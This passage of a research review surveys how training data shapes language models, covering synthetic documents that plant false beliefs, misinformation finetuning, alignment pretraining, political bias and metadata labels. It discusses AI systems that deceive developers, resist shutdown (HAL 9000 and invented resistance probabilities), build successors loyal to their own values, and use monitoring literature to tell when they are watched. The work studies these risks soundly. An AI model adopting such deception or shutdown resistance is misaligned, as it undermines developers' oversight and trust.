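Slocum and colleagues next added a notice to the top of every generated document, stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the planted claims and identified what was wrong with them. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't help either.

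The model could interpret the notices correctly. When the researchers showed it the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it cited the notice and concluded that the documents were false. *Shared Imagination* (2024) reports a comparable gap for text in a prompt. When asked directly, models could often identify that a passage described an invented concept, but they chose the option "the concept does not exist" much less often when answering questions about the concept.

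The loss function helps explain why a notice has so little effect. Suppose the model gives the planted claim a probability of a in a document with the notice and b in ordinary text without it. Each labelled document that states the claim then adds

$$-\log a$$

to the loss. Training raises a, and b doesn't appear in the formula at all. The lowest loss is compatible with a model that confines the claim to labelled documents and with one that repeats it everywhere. Only other training text, such as recipes that say 350°F, would penalise a high b, and random web pages seldom mention any particular claim. Egregious claims conflict with much more of what the model already knows, which may be why the notices worked better against them.

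This argument shows that nothing in the training prevents the belief, but we can't use it to predict which way a model will generalise. In the implicit meta-learning experiments, the tags did affect what models absorbed, after training had shown which tag went with wrong answers. No such training had linked the notices here to wrong answers. Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and found no clear difference in the models' belief.

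The result was very different when they told the model to pretend. They trained it on generated conversations, each with an instruction to act as if the planted claims were true. The instruction listed the claims and labelled them as false. When they tested the model without the instruction, it didn't hold the planted beliefs, even the plausible ones.

Neither the conversational format nor the instruction to pretend was enough on its own. Conversations with an ordinary notice of falsehood still led the model to believe the plausible claims. Putting the instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others. Slocum and colleagues suspect that combining the two makes the model play a role, so that training changes the role without changing the model's usual answers.

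Copying from the instruction may also contribute. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's score is p − 1. An instruction that already contains the claim might raise p from 0.01 to 0.95, which would shrink the gradient's magnitude from 0.99 to 0.05 and leave little to store in the parameters. But the longer notice also summarised the claims, and it didn't protect against the plausible ones. Testing an instruction to pretend that doesn't list the claims would help to separate the effect of role-play from that of copying.

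### Editing the gradient instead of the text

If a written label doesn't affect what the model stores, a developer could try to change the training update itself. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a module that does this for Qwen3-8B. Penman trained the model on false or invented subjects and measured how often it gave a coherent answer that treated them as false. The table shows averages across Penman's four test sets.

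| Training | Ed Sheeran as Olympic 100-metre champion | An invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Documents labelled as fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| Module for "this is fiction" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% | 88% |
| Module for "this is planted test material" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% | 95% |

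Penman's summary figures are about 9% for labelled documents and about 91% with the module. The second figure appears to be an average of the module's two versions. Labelling the documents as fiction brought no improvement over leaving them unlabelled (first row), although the figures for the dentist are too uncertain to show that labels made things worse.

The module works on an adapter with two parameter matrices, A and B. As the model trains on a document, the module receives the adapter's input x, its current output BAx and the gradient g_out of the loss at that output. From these it calculates a correction r and adds it to the gradient g that would otherwise update A and B:

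$$g' = g + r_\psi(x,\; BAx,\; g_{\text{out}})$$

The module's own parameters, ψ, come from an earlier round of training. Penman repeatedly trained adapters through the module on false documents, then compared the adapted model's answers with those of a teacher, a copy of the model whose prompt explained that the material was fictional. It adjusted ψ to bring the two sets of answers closer together. A second part of the objective kept answers to unrelated questions close to the original model's. After this training, the module stays fixed and can handle new documents without a teacher.

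The documents that go through the module have no label, so whoever switches it on has to know which ones are fiction. Penman applied the module only to the planted documents and let ordinary text train the model as usual. A developer could use a genre classifier to pick out stories, but that wouldn't identify a false claim in a newspaper.

So far the evidence covers only one modestly sized model, and none of the experiments trained all its parameters. The module also fails to produce its frame if the learning rate is lower than the one it was designed for, and each new frame or model requires another round of training, which took about 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On the first two subjects, training the model to imitate the teacher directly did at least as well as the "fiction" module, but that requires new questions and teacher answers for each subject.

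### Direct answers and later decisions

Penman's results depend on models' answers to questions about the planted material. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether such answers predict how a model uses a fact. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 per country, and trained matched copies on the true capitals. None of the statements carried a label.

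The models then played a game with eight city cards. Each model answered seven questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the card that best fitted the answers. Because the rule never changed, any difference in the card chosen had to come from the model's answers. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital: true training | Game picks false capital: false training | Game picks true capital: true training | Game picks true capital: false training |
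|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Models that almost always preferred the false capital in a direct test seldom led the game to choose it. Part of this gap comes from the rule, which can correct a single wrong answer. Only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false one normally needs three of those four answers. If each answer favours it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least three is

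$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4$$

The smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital 42.4% of the time on a single separating question. From that figure, the formula predicts 21%, very close to the actual rate. The agreement may be partly luck, since the formula ignores ties, but it suggests that the rule accounts for the fall from 42% to 21% and that changing the form of the question accounts for the larger fall from 100% to 42%.

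A model that answered a direct question correctly didn't always make a good decision either. In a run with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. In these cases, training had moved the model's preference towards the false answer without quite reversing it.

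Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one model by training it on the true statements. Afterwards, it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the game ended on the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. A model with the same corrective training but no earlier false training scored 88.4%. The repaired model had become nearly useless at the yes-or-no questions. Hidden belief in the false capitals doesn't explain its low score, because the game ended on them on only 25 of 825 boards. When the earlier training had mixed the false statements with the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The severe damage may therefore be specific to replacing every true statement.

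A second experiment used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for a range of reasons, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After Qwen3.5 models were trained on the posts, 15 of their 36 accounts of the fires presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 accounts gave the number 183.

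Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on rewritten passages to separate the effect of the number from that of the wording. When the passages gave the correct number, 24, but mentioned "arrests for arson", 58.3% of the model's answers falsely claimed arrests. No answers did so when the passages gave the wrong number but described the charges accurately. Checking only for the false number would therefore miss much of the misinformation. The percentages are rough because the experiments used one model with three training runs per condition.

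### The Harry Potter objection

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that Qwen3-14B gives Harry Potter only a 1% chance of being real, measured by having the model complete a sentence about whether he is real or fictional. This is surprising if models believe documents that are labelled false, because the Harry Potter novels carry no such label and a corpus may include many copies. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief usually emerged with between 1 million and 5 million tokens of generated text. The novels contain about a million words, so a few passes over them would supply that much.

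One possible reason is that the corpus also contains reviews of the Harry Potter books, interviews with their author and cast lists for the films. Nothing in the formula for labelled documents limited b, the probability of the claim in ordinary text. Pages that discuss Harry Potter as a character do limit it, because a model that treated him as a real person would predict them badly. Slocum and colleagues' documents were not accompanied by pages of this kind.

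The other possible reason is the concentration and timing of the text. In synthetic document finetuning, half the documents concern one claim, and the model sees them all after its other training is finished. The same 20 million tokens would make up about three millionths of Olmo 3's pre-training mix. A model that has to predict novels, news and encyclopedias side by side may learn to keep a novel's invented world separate from fact, even when the training data contains no reviews of that novel.

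Nutter and colleagues' results show that concentrated finetuning can make a model worse at telling real entities from fictional ones, even when the training documents are about something else. They finetuned Qwen3-14B on generated documents about an AI model with an unusual behaviour, such as promoting itself. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but the model's probability that he was real rose from 1% to 55%. The figure was 25% when the researchers instead trained the same kind of update on the pre-trained model, before its training as an assistant, and added it to the finished one. A probe also separated real entities from made-up ones less clearly after finetuning, so the change wasn't only a habit of answering "real". Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that finetuning on a single false claim weakened a model's separation of real and invented names.

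The reviews and interviews in pre-training therefore didn't protect the model from later finetuning on something else. A masked tag like the one in Slocum and colleagues' recipe reduced the damage, lowering the average probability for well-known fictional names from 51.7% to 25.7%. This general damage may therefore explain less of the failure of written notices in their experiments than Harry Potter's 55% suggests.

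An experiment to separate the two explanations would train models from scratch on data that includes several hundred invented stories, each with the same notice that it is fiction. Half the models would see the stories throughout pre-training, and the other half would see them in one block at the end. Within each group, half the models would also get reviews, interviews and encyclopedia entries that discuss the stories as fiction, and the rest would get unrelated text of the same length. All the models would then get the same assistant training, which would come last because Nutter and colleagues' results suggest that finetuning after it does extra damage. The table gives the level of belief in the stories' claims that each explanation predicts.

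| Placement of stories | Texts discussing them as fiction | Prediction if concentration causes belief | Prediction if missing discussion causes belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through pre-training | No | Low | High |
| Spread through pre-training | Yes | Low | Low |
| One block at the end | No | High | High |
| One block at the end | Yes | High | Low |

The explanations predict different results in the first and last rows. If both causes matter, belief should be highest in the third row and lowest in the second. The tests would need to include indirect tasks as well as direct questions, because Tian and Rizoiu's models could pass one kind and fail the other. Labels used throughout pre-training would need a separate comparison, with some stories left unlabelled.

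Researchers could test the last row with less compute by changing Slocum and colleagues' finetuning recipe, replacing some of the 40,000 web pages with reviews and articles that treat the planted claim as the plot of a novel. If the model then no longer treated the claim as true, discussion elsewhere in the training data would be enough to counter the claim even in concentrated finetuning. If the model still treated it as true, the concentration of the finetuning data would be the more likely cause, but confirming this would require pre-training a model with the stories spread through its data.

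## How stories and opinions affect a model's conduct

A model that treats Harry Potter as fictional can still learn from the novels how wizards talk and duel. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. A model can likewise represent HAL as invented and still learn how computers in stories tend to react when people want to switch them off. Even a perfect fiction label wouldn't prevent this, because it would only mark the events as invented.

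Opinion writing can also influence the views a model expresses, even if it contains no false statements. Each forum post in favour of lower taxes, for instance, gives the model another example of a writer who wants them. To predict such posts well, the model must learn which views are common and who tends to hold them. It may then give the common view when asked for its own.

### Why writing about AI could affect an AI

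Developers usually tell an assistant model that it is an AI. The model still works by predicting text, so its answer depends partly on how AIs behaved in the documents it trained on. If c stands for a kind of character, the prediction has the same form as the earlier one for sources:

$$p(\text{action} \mid \text{AI}) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{AI})\; p(\text{action} \mid c)$$

Suppose the word "AI" suggests a scheming machine with a probability of 30% and a helpful one with a probability of 70%, and that the two resist being switched off 90% and 5% of the time. The model then gives resistance a probability of 30.5%. If more documents about helpful machines cut the scheming machine's share to 10%, the figure falls to 13.5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

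Descriptions of a behaviour can affect how a model acts, even without examples to imitate. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on paraphrased descriptions of what a chatbot does, the model sometimes did the same thing. If most writing about AIs describes ones that deceive their makers, training on it could help produce such AIs. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or seeking power.

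### Pre-training on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's filtered web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The researchers compared four versions:

- a baseline trained on the ordinary text
- a model trained after a filter had removed most text about AI
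- a model with added documents about misaligned AIs, amounting to about 1% of its training tokens
- a model with the same amount of added text about aligned AIs, which do what their developers intend

The researchers wrote the tests before the documents. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety. Every question describes a dilemma and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it appear to follow the specification while being loyal to the AI's own values.

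For each question in the first group, language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar dilemma and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents explain why the AI made its choice and rejected the alternative. The writing models' instructions were to paraphrase the two options instead of quoting them. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends beyond the dilemmas the documents were written for.

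After pre-training, all four models went through the same assistant training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column is for the first group of questions, without an added instruction to be helpful or honest.

| Pre-training data | First group of questions | Textbook questions | First group, after assistant training |
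|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Assistant training narrowed the gap with the baseline from 36 points to 22. The differences remained after the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice exercises.

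The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The misaligned examples raised the score by only 6 points on the questions they were written for and had no effect on the textbook questions. After assistant training, the model trained on them did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

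Timing may matter more than quantity. When the researchers added misaligned examples only during midtraining, using about a tenth as many tokens, the score rose to 67%. When they put that smaller amount into a final stage of one billion tokens, it rose to 73.5%. Both models still scored about 45% after assistant training, 10 points above the baseline. This resembles the effect of concentrated finetuning on false beliefs and suggests that the same text affects a model less when it is spread through a long training run.

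The baseline's 45% is poor evidence that ordinary web text had taught it to prefer misaligned actions. With two options, a model that guesses gets 50%, and so does one that always picks the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The baseline tended to favour one position more than the other models did, and this tendency could explain some of its gap with the filtered model. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may also have contributed.

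### What the questions measure

The 6.9-billion-parameter models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. They weren't capable enough for the researchers to test whether they would carry out a deception. GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure which of two recognisable roles a small model adopts.

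The effect was also fairly narrow. On a standard personality test, the four models differed little in traits such as agreeableness and openness. Further training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all of them misaligned on unrelated questions, and the aligned examples did not consistently protect against this.

Another experiment suggests such effects may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 generated documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The paper isn't entirely consistent on this, since its list of contributions describes the improvement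 as surviving conventional finetuning.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents and trained only an adapter, while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens and trained the whole model. A developer who adds a small set of documents late in training can't assume the effect will last as well as it did in the larger experiment.

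### How much of the material was fiction

Tice and colleagues list six forms of document: research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. Only the last two are fiction in the ordinary sense. If these were the only forms and were equally common, fiction would make up a third of the documents.

In another sense, nearly all of these documents were invented. One news article reports an experiment at "NovaAI Safety Lab", where an AI chose to make its reasoning easier for people to check. A model could learn from this article how AIs behave, although the events never happened. The form of the documents may matter less than how much of their text is about AI conduct, because almost every paragraph is about an AI's decision and the reasons for it.

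The researchers also tried training on proper stories, with disappointing results. One collection contained 5,219 roughly novel-length works (881 million tokens in total) based on public-domain fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. A second had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token with no earlier meaning. They added each collection to the midtraining data of a model whose earlier data contained little about AI.

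Neither collection had nearly as much effect as the targeted documents. The second helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was the character with the special name, so the model had linked good behaviour to that character more than to AIs in general.

Tice and colleagues offer two possible explanations: most of the stories' text is about plot, scenery and other characters, and their AIs rarely face dilemmas like those in the test. The targeted documents, by contrast, were written to match half the test. A comparison using stories about the same dilemmas would show whether the narrative form itself makes the lesson harder to learn. Until then, this experiment gives little support to the idea that a few thousand heartwarming novels would improve a model's conduct.

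### Removing bad portrayals or adding good ones

A developer worried about stories like HAL's can remove them, add better examples or do both. The table compares these options after assistant training by their results on the first group of questions and their average score on seven tests of general ability.

| Change to the training data | Misaligned answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 49% |
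| Remove text about AI | 31% | 48% |
| Add aligned examples throughout | 13% | 45% |
| Add aligned examples at the very end | 15% | 47% |
| Remove text about AI and add aligned examples throughout | 16% | 47% |

Adding examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both was not clearly better than adding examples alone. Adding examples lowered general ability by 2 to 4 points, compared with 1 point for filtering, although differences of this size could be due to chance.

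Adding documents is also cheap. The researchers bought tokens from commercial models for about $500 per billion, so the 500 million tokens for the late version would cost $250. One complete training run cost about $35,000. For a model the size of Olmo 3, adding enough documents to make up 1% of the pre-training mix would cost about $30,000, far less than the training run.

Filtering discards more text. The keyword filter removed any document that mentioned Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data, including a news report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking. The researchers accepted such mistakes because they wanted to catch nearly everything about misaligned AI, and they say the filter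 probably isn't suitable for commercial models.

A more precise filter would still remove knowledge that safety researchers need. The blocklist included the names of organisations that study AI safety, such as Redwood Research, so it removed technical work on detecting deception along with stories about deceptive machines. A model trained without this work would be less useful to someone designing a test for hidden goals or reviewing another model's behaviour. The filtered model scored 53% on MMLU, the same as the baseline, but none of the seven ability tests covers AI safety, so they wouldn't detect this loss.

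The same literature could also help a misaligned model avoid detection. For example, Tice and colleagues say that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning might help the model infer when someone is watching. They suggest adding good examples, putting existing discussions of misalignment in a better context, and filtering only the most harmful material. A developer could instead train a second, unfiltered model for safety research, but this would roughly double the cost of pre-training.

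Another argument against removing every bad example comes from the aligned documents, many of which describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. A model that has never encountered the harmful action has less opportunity to learn why an AI should refuse. Before assistant training, the filtered model scored worse than the baseline on tests of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and its results were closer to chance. The researchers suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system was supposed to behave.

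### Political opinion in the corpus

Researchers can run a similar experiment with political text by training otherwise identical models on opposing views. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They collected left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist or non-political text from both news sites and Reddit, then further trained a separate copy of each model on each of the six collections. They measured the results with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives social and economic scores between −10 and 10.

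Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right, but most shifts were small. The main exception was RoBERTa, whose social score moved from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. On average, Reddit moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on its economic score, moving it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because political arguments on social media focus more on social issues, while news often covers the economy.

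The researchers also turned the further-trained versions of RoBERTa into misinformation detectors. Those trained on left-leaning text were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more false claims from left-leaning ones, while those trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. Opinions in a corpus can therefore influence which factual claims a model classifies as false.

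Both models are now very old, and the researchers gave each one concentrated training on one kind of text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, instead studied real corpora and the models trained on them. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

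They then compared the positions in the data with the models' own on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, the position of the data is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. To find the models' positions, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each one, with varied wording and instructions. The table gives the main results, with correlations calculated across the eight issues.

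| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, before assistant training | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.92 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3's assistant conversations | Olmo 3, after training on them | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.96 |

Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the models mostly took left-leaning positions. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Olmo 3 already leaned left before assistant training, so the conversations used in that training can't be the only source of its positions, although they were more one-sided than the web text. The result for Pythia isn't statistically significant, and Pythia gave many invalid answers.

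These correlations are weaker evidence of cause than they look. The positions in the study's four pre-training datasets were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets. Falcon 2's answers would therefore probably match Dolma 3 about as well as they match RefinedWeb, the dataset it was trained on. The estimates are also uncertain because they are based on only eight issues. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the models by a corresponding amount.

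*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites more direct evidence from research in which further pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data to address state propaganda. Its developers argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so agreement among Russian web pages doesn't show what people there freely believe.

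### Generated documents and ordinary text

The largest doubt about these experiments is whether novels and posts in an ordinary corpus have similar effects. Creative writing made up 5.4% of tokens in the DCLM-filtered text that Wettig and colleagues analysed. If the same share holds for the corpus that Tice and colleagues used, their models trained on about 27 billion tokens of creative writing. Nobody has counted how much of this is about AI. If 1% were, stories about AI would supply 270 million tokens, about a twentieth of the amount in the added documents. Much of that would be dialogue and scenery, and few of the stories would concern the dilemmas in the test.

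The filtering experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of ordinary text, because it removed documents that were already in the training data. But it removed news, software documentation and research along with fiction, and the words that most often triggered the filter were technical terms such as "machine learning". The fall from 45% to 31% therefore doesn't measure how much science fiction contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to remove only the stories about AI and replace them with other stories of similar length.

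Experiments on opinion differ just as much from real corpora. Feng and colleagues could attribute a change to partisan text because each of their collections had a single leaning, whereas about 94% of the documents sampled from Dolma 3 had no clear leaning and the rest were a mix of left- and right-leaning text. They also found that adding more partisan text and making more passes over it didn't keep moving RoBERTa towards the political extremes, so we can't estimate a real corpus's effect by simply scaling the shift in such an experiment to the amount of political text in the corpus.

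## Telling the model where a text came from

A developer could keep every document and restore the source information that extraction removes, rather than add good examples or filter out bad ones. In metadata conditioning, each training document starts with a label, such as its web address, which the model uses as context when predicting the text. Crawlers already record the address, so adding it takes almost no extra work.

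### Labels for the first 90% of training

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, introduced the best-known version, MeCo. For the first 90% of training, a line with the name of the website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", comes before each document. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels. If m_d is the label of document d, the loss on that document in the first stage is

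$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\sum_{i=1}^{K_d} \log p_\theta(x_{d,i} \mid m_d, x_{d,<i})$$

The sum covers the document's tokens but not the label's, so the model learns to use labels without learning to write them.

The unlabelled stage is necessary because people don't usually type a web address before a question. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels and 56.7 for MeCo. Mixing labelled and unlabelled documents from the start, in the same proportions as MeCo, gave 56.4.

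Gao and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on DCLM's filtered text. They trained the largest on 80 billion tokens and the others on 160 billion. MeCo raised the average score at every size, and at 1.6 billion parameters it also raised the average on two other web corpora. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reached 56.7 after 160 billion tokens with MeCo, a third fewer than the 240 billion it needed with ordinary training.

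The improvement was uneven. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose by 5.2 points and accounted for more than half of the average gain. Three of the ten scores fell. The researchers trained each model only once, though they argue that chance variation should be small. The model trained with MeCo also predicted held-out text no better than the one trained the ordinary way.

The addresses didn't need to mean anything. When the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string, the average was still 56.7. The model apparently needs only a signal of which documents belong together, much as models learned to treat random tags as source cues in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Short topic labels from a language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6, so the groups don't have to be websites either. Keeping only the ending of the address,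 such as "org", gave 56.2.

### Which labels help

The first follow-up study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025), compared several kinds of label by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The researchers labelled 90% of the training sequences and spread the unlabelled ones evenly through training. If a document was too long for one sequence, every piece got the label. All 35 fragments of *Moby-Dick* would therefore carry one, whereas an ordinary title page would appear only in the first.

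Full web addresses were the only labels that helped. With them, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. FineWeb-Edu's quality scores and WebOrganizer's topics and formats did not clearly help, and adding either to the address cancelled the benefit of the address. Addresses helped more when each prompt included five worked examples. The final average was then 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7.

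Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's recipe and got no improvement over ordinary training. Their result makes the one-third saving less certain, but they used different data, a different model and different testing software, so it doesn't refute the original result.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had already offered an explanation for the effect of prompt length. They trained models on artificial languages with five levels of grammar rules and two versions of each level, which makes 32 possible grammars. Half the training sequences had labels showing which versions had produced them. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and counted how often it finished the sequence grammatically.

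| Tokens in prompt | No labels in training | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with more labels almost always failed. Classifiers that read the models' activations also had much more trouble identifying the grammar from short prompts when the models had been trained with labels. These models probably got less practice at inferring the grammar from the text because the labels made that unnecessary. Real text isn't a set of 32 grammars, but many questions to an assistant are short, so labels meant to help with fiction could cause a similar problem.

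In *Beyond URLs* (November 2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues revised the conclusion that only addresses help. They used the same model size and corpus but made the other labels more detailed. They kept one decimal place in the quality scores instead of rounding them to 3, 4 or 5, and had a language model write a free-form description of each document's topic and format. The table shows the averages when each prompt included five worked examples.

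| Label before the document | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 |
| The same five new tokens every time | 47.1 |

The model trained with detailed quality scores matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens, the same saving as with addresses, though its final average was slightly lower. So the May study's quality scores probably failed because they were rounded. Combining detailed scores with addresses again brought no lasting benefit.

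Fan and colleagues conclude that labels help when they are fine-grained. The comparisons within each kind of label fit this conclusion, but the number of different labels can't be the only factor. Detailed quality scores helped with only about 26 values, while the fixed topics and formats didn't help despite having 576 combinations.

The label in the last row of the table was the same five tokens for every document, so it contained no information about sources, yet it produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the full address. Part of the benefit of addresses may therefore have little to do with where a text came from. The comparison is slightly unequal, because the scores of the successful labels are averages over three training runs and the ordinary model's score appears to come from one.

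Another part may come from the page's title. The path at the end of an address often summarises the page, so the model can copy words from it. The average was 47.2 with only the website's name as the label and 46.9 with only the path.

The November study's other new result is that labels can also speed up training when they come after the document. A label there can't help the model predict the text, but its tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to predict the label from the text. With the best of these labels, the model matched the ordinary model after 80 billion tokens, 20% fewer than the ordinary model needed. A genre label after each story would also give the model practice at recognising stories, though the study didn't test this. Labels at the front weakened that kind of skill in the grammar experiments.

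### Prompting with a chosen source

Once a model has trained with labels, a developer can put one in the prompt. In the earlier example, the model gave Canberra a probability of 89% because it allowed for a 20% chance that the text was a joking forum thread. An encyclopedia's address in the prompt would remove most of that uncertainty and raise the probability towards 99%.

Gao and colleagues tried this with web addresses they invented to suit each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for science questions. MeCo's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model's rose by only 0.1. The choice of website mattered more when the prompts contained no worked examples. On a test of common-sense questions, MeCo scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Using Wikipedia's address also made the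 text MeCo generated less toxic.

A stronger method exaggerates the label's effect. Fan and colleagues calculated the model's raw score for each possible next token with the label (z_label) and without it (z_none), then combined them:

$$z = z_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{label}} - z_{\text{none}})$$

The label has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and a stronger effect when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and a label for a personal blog about fashion, the model generated the explanation that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

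That label makes nonsense more likely, but a respectable one doesn't guarantee accuracy. Given the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin, which was discovered in Canada, and the X-ray, which was discovered in Germany. The label had shifted the answer towards the subject and tone of a medical article. GPT-4o generally rated continuations with amplified labels more highly, but its ratings combined correctness with coherence, relevance and reasonableness, so they don't show whether the number of false statements fell.

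### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found reason to expect that labels would help models learn facts. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates and employers. One eighth of the tokens described a limited group of people, whose details each appeared 100 times during training. The other seven eighths came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. They called the repeated biographies useful and the rest junk, and estimated how many bits of useful knowledge the models stored.

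Without junk, a model stored about one bit per parameter. Junk could cut this by a factor of 20, even when the model saw each useful fact just as often. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. With the token, a model that saw each useful fact 300 times stored as much as a model trained without junk that saw each fact 100 times.
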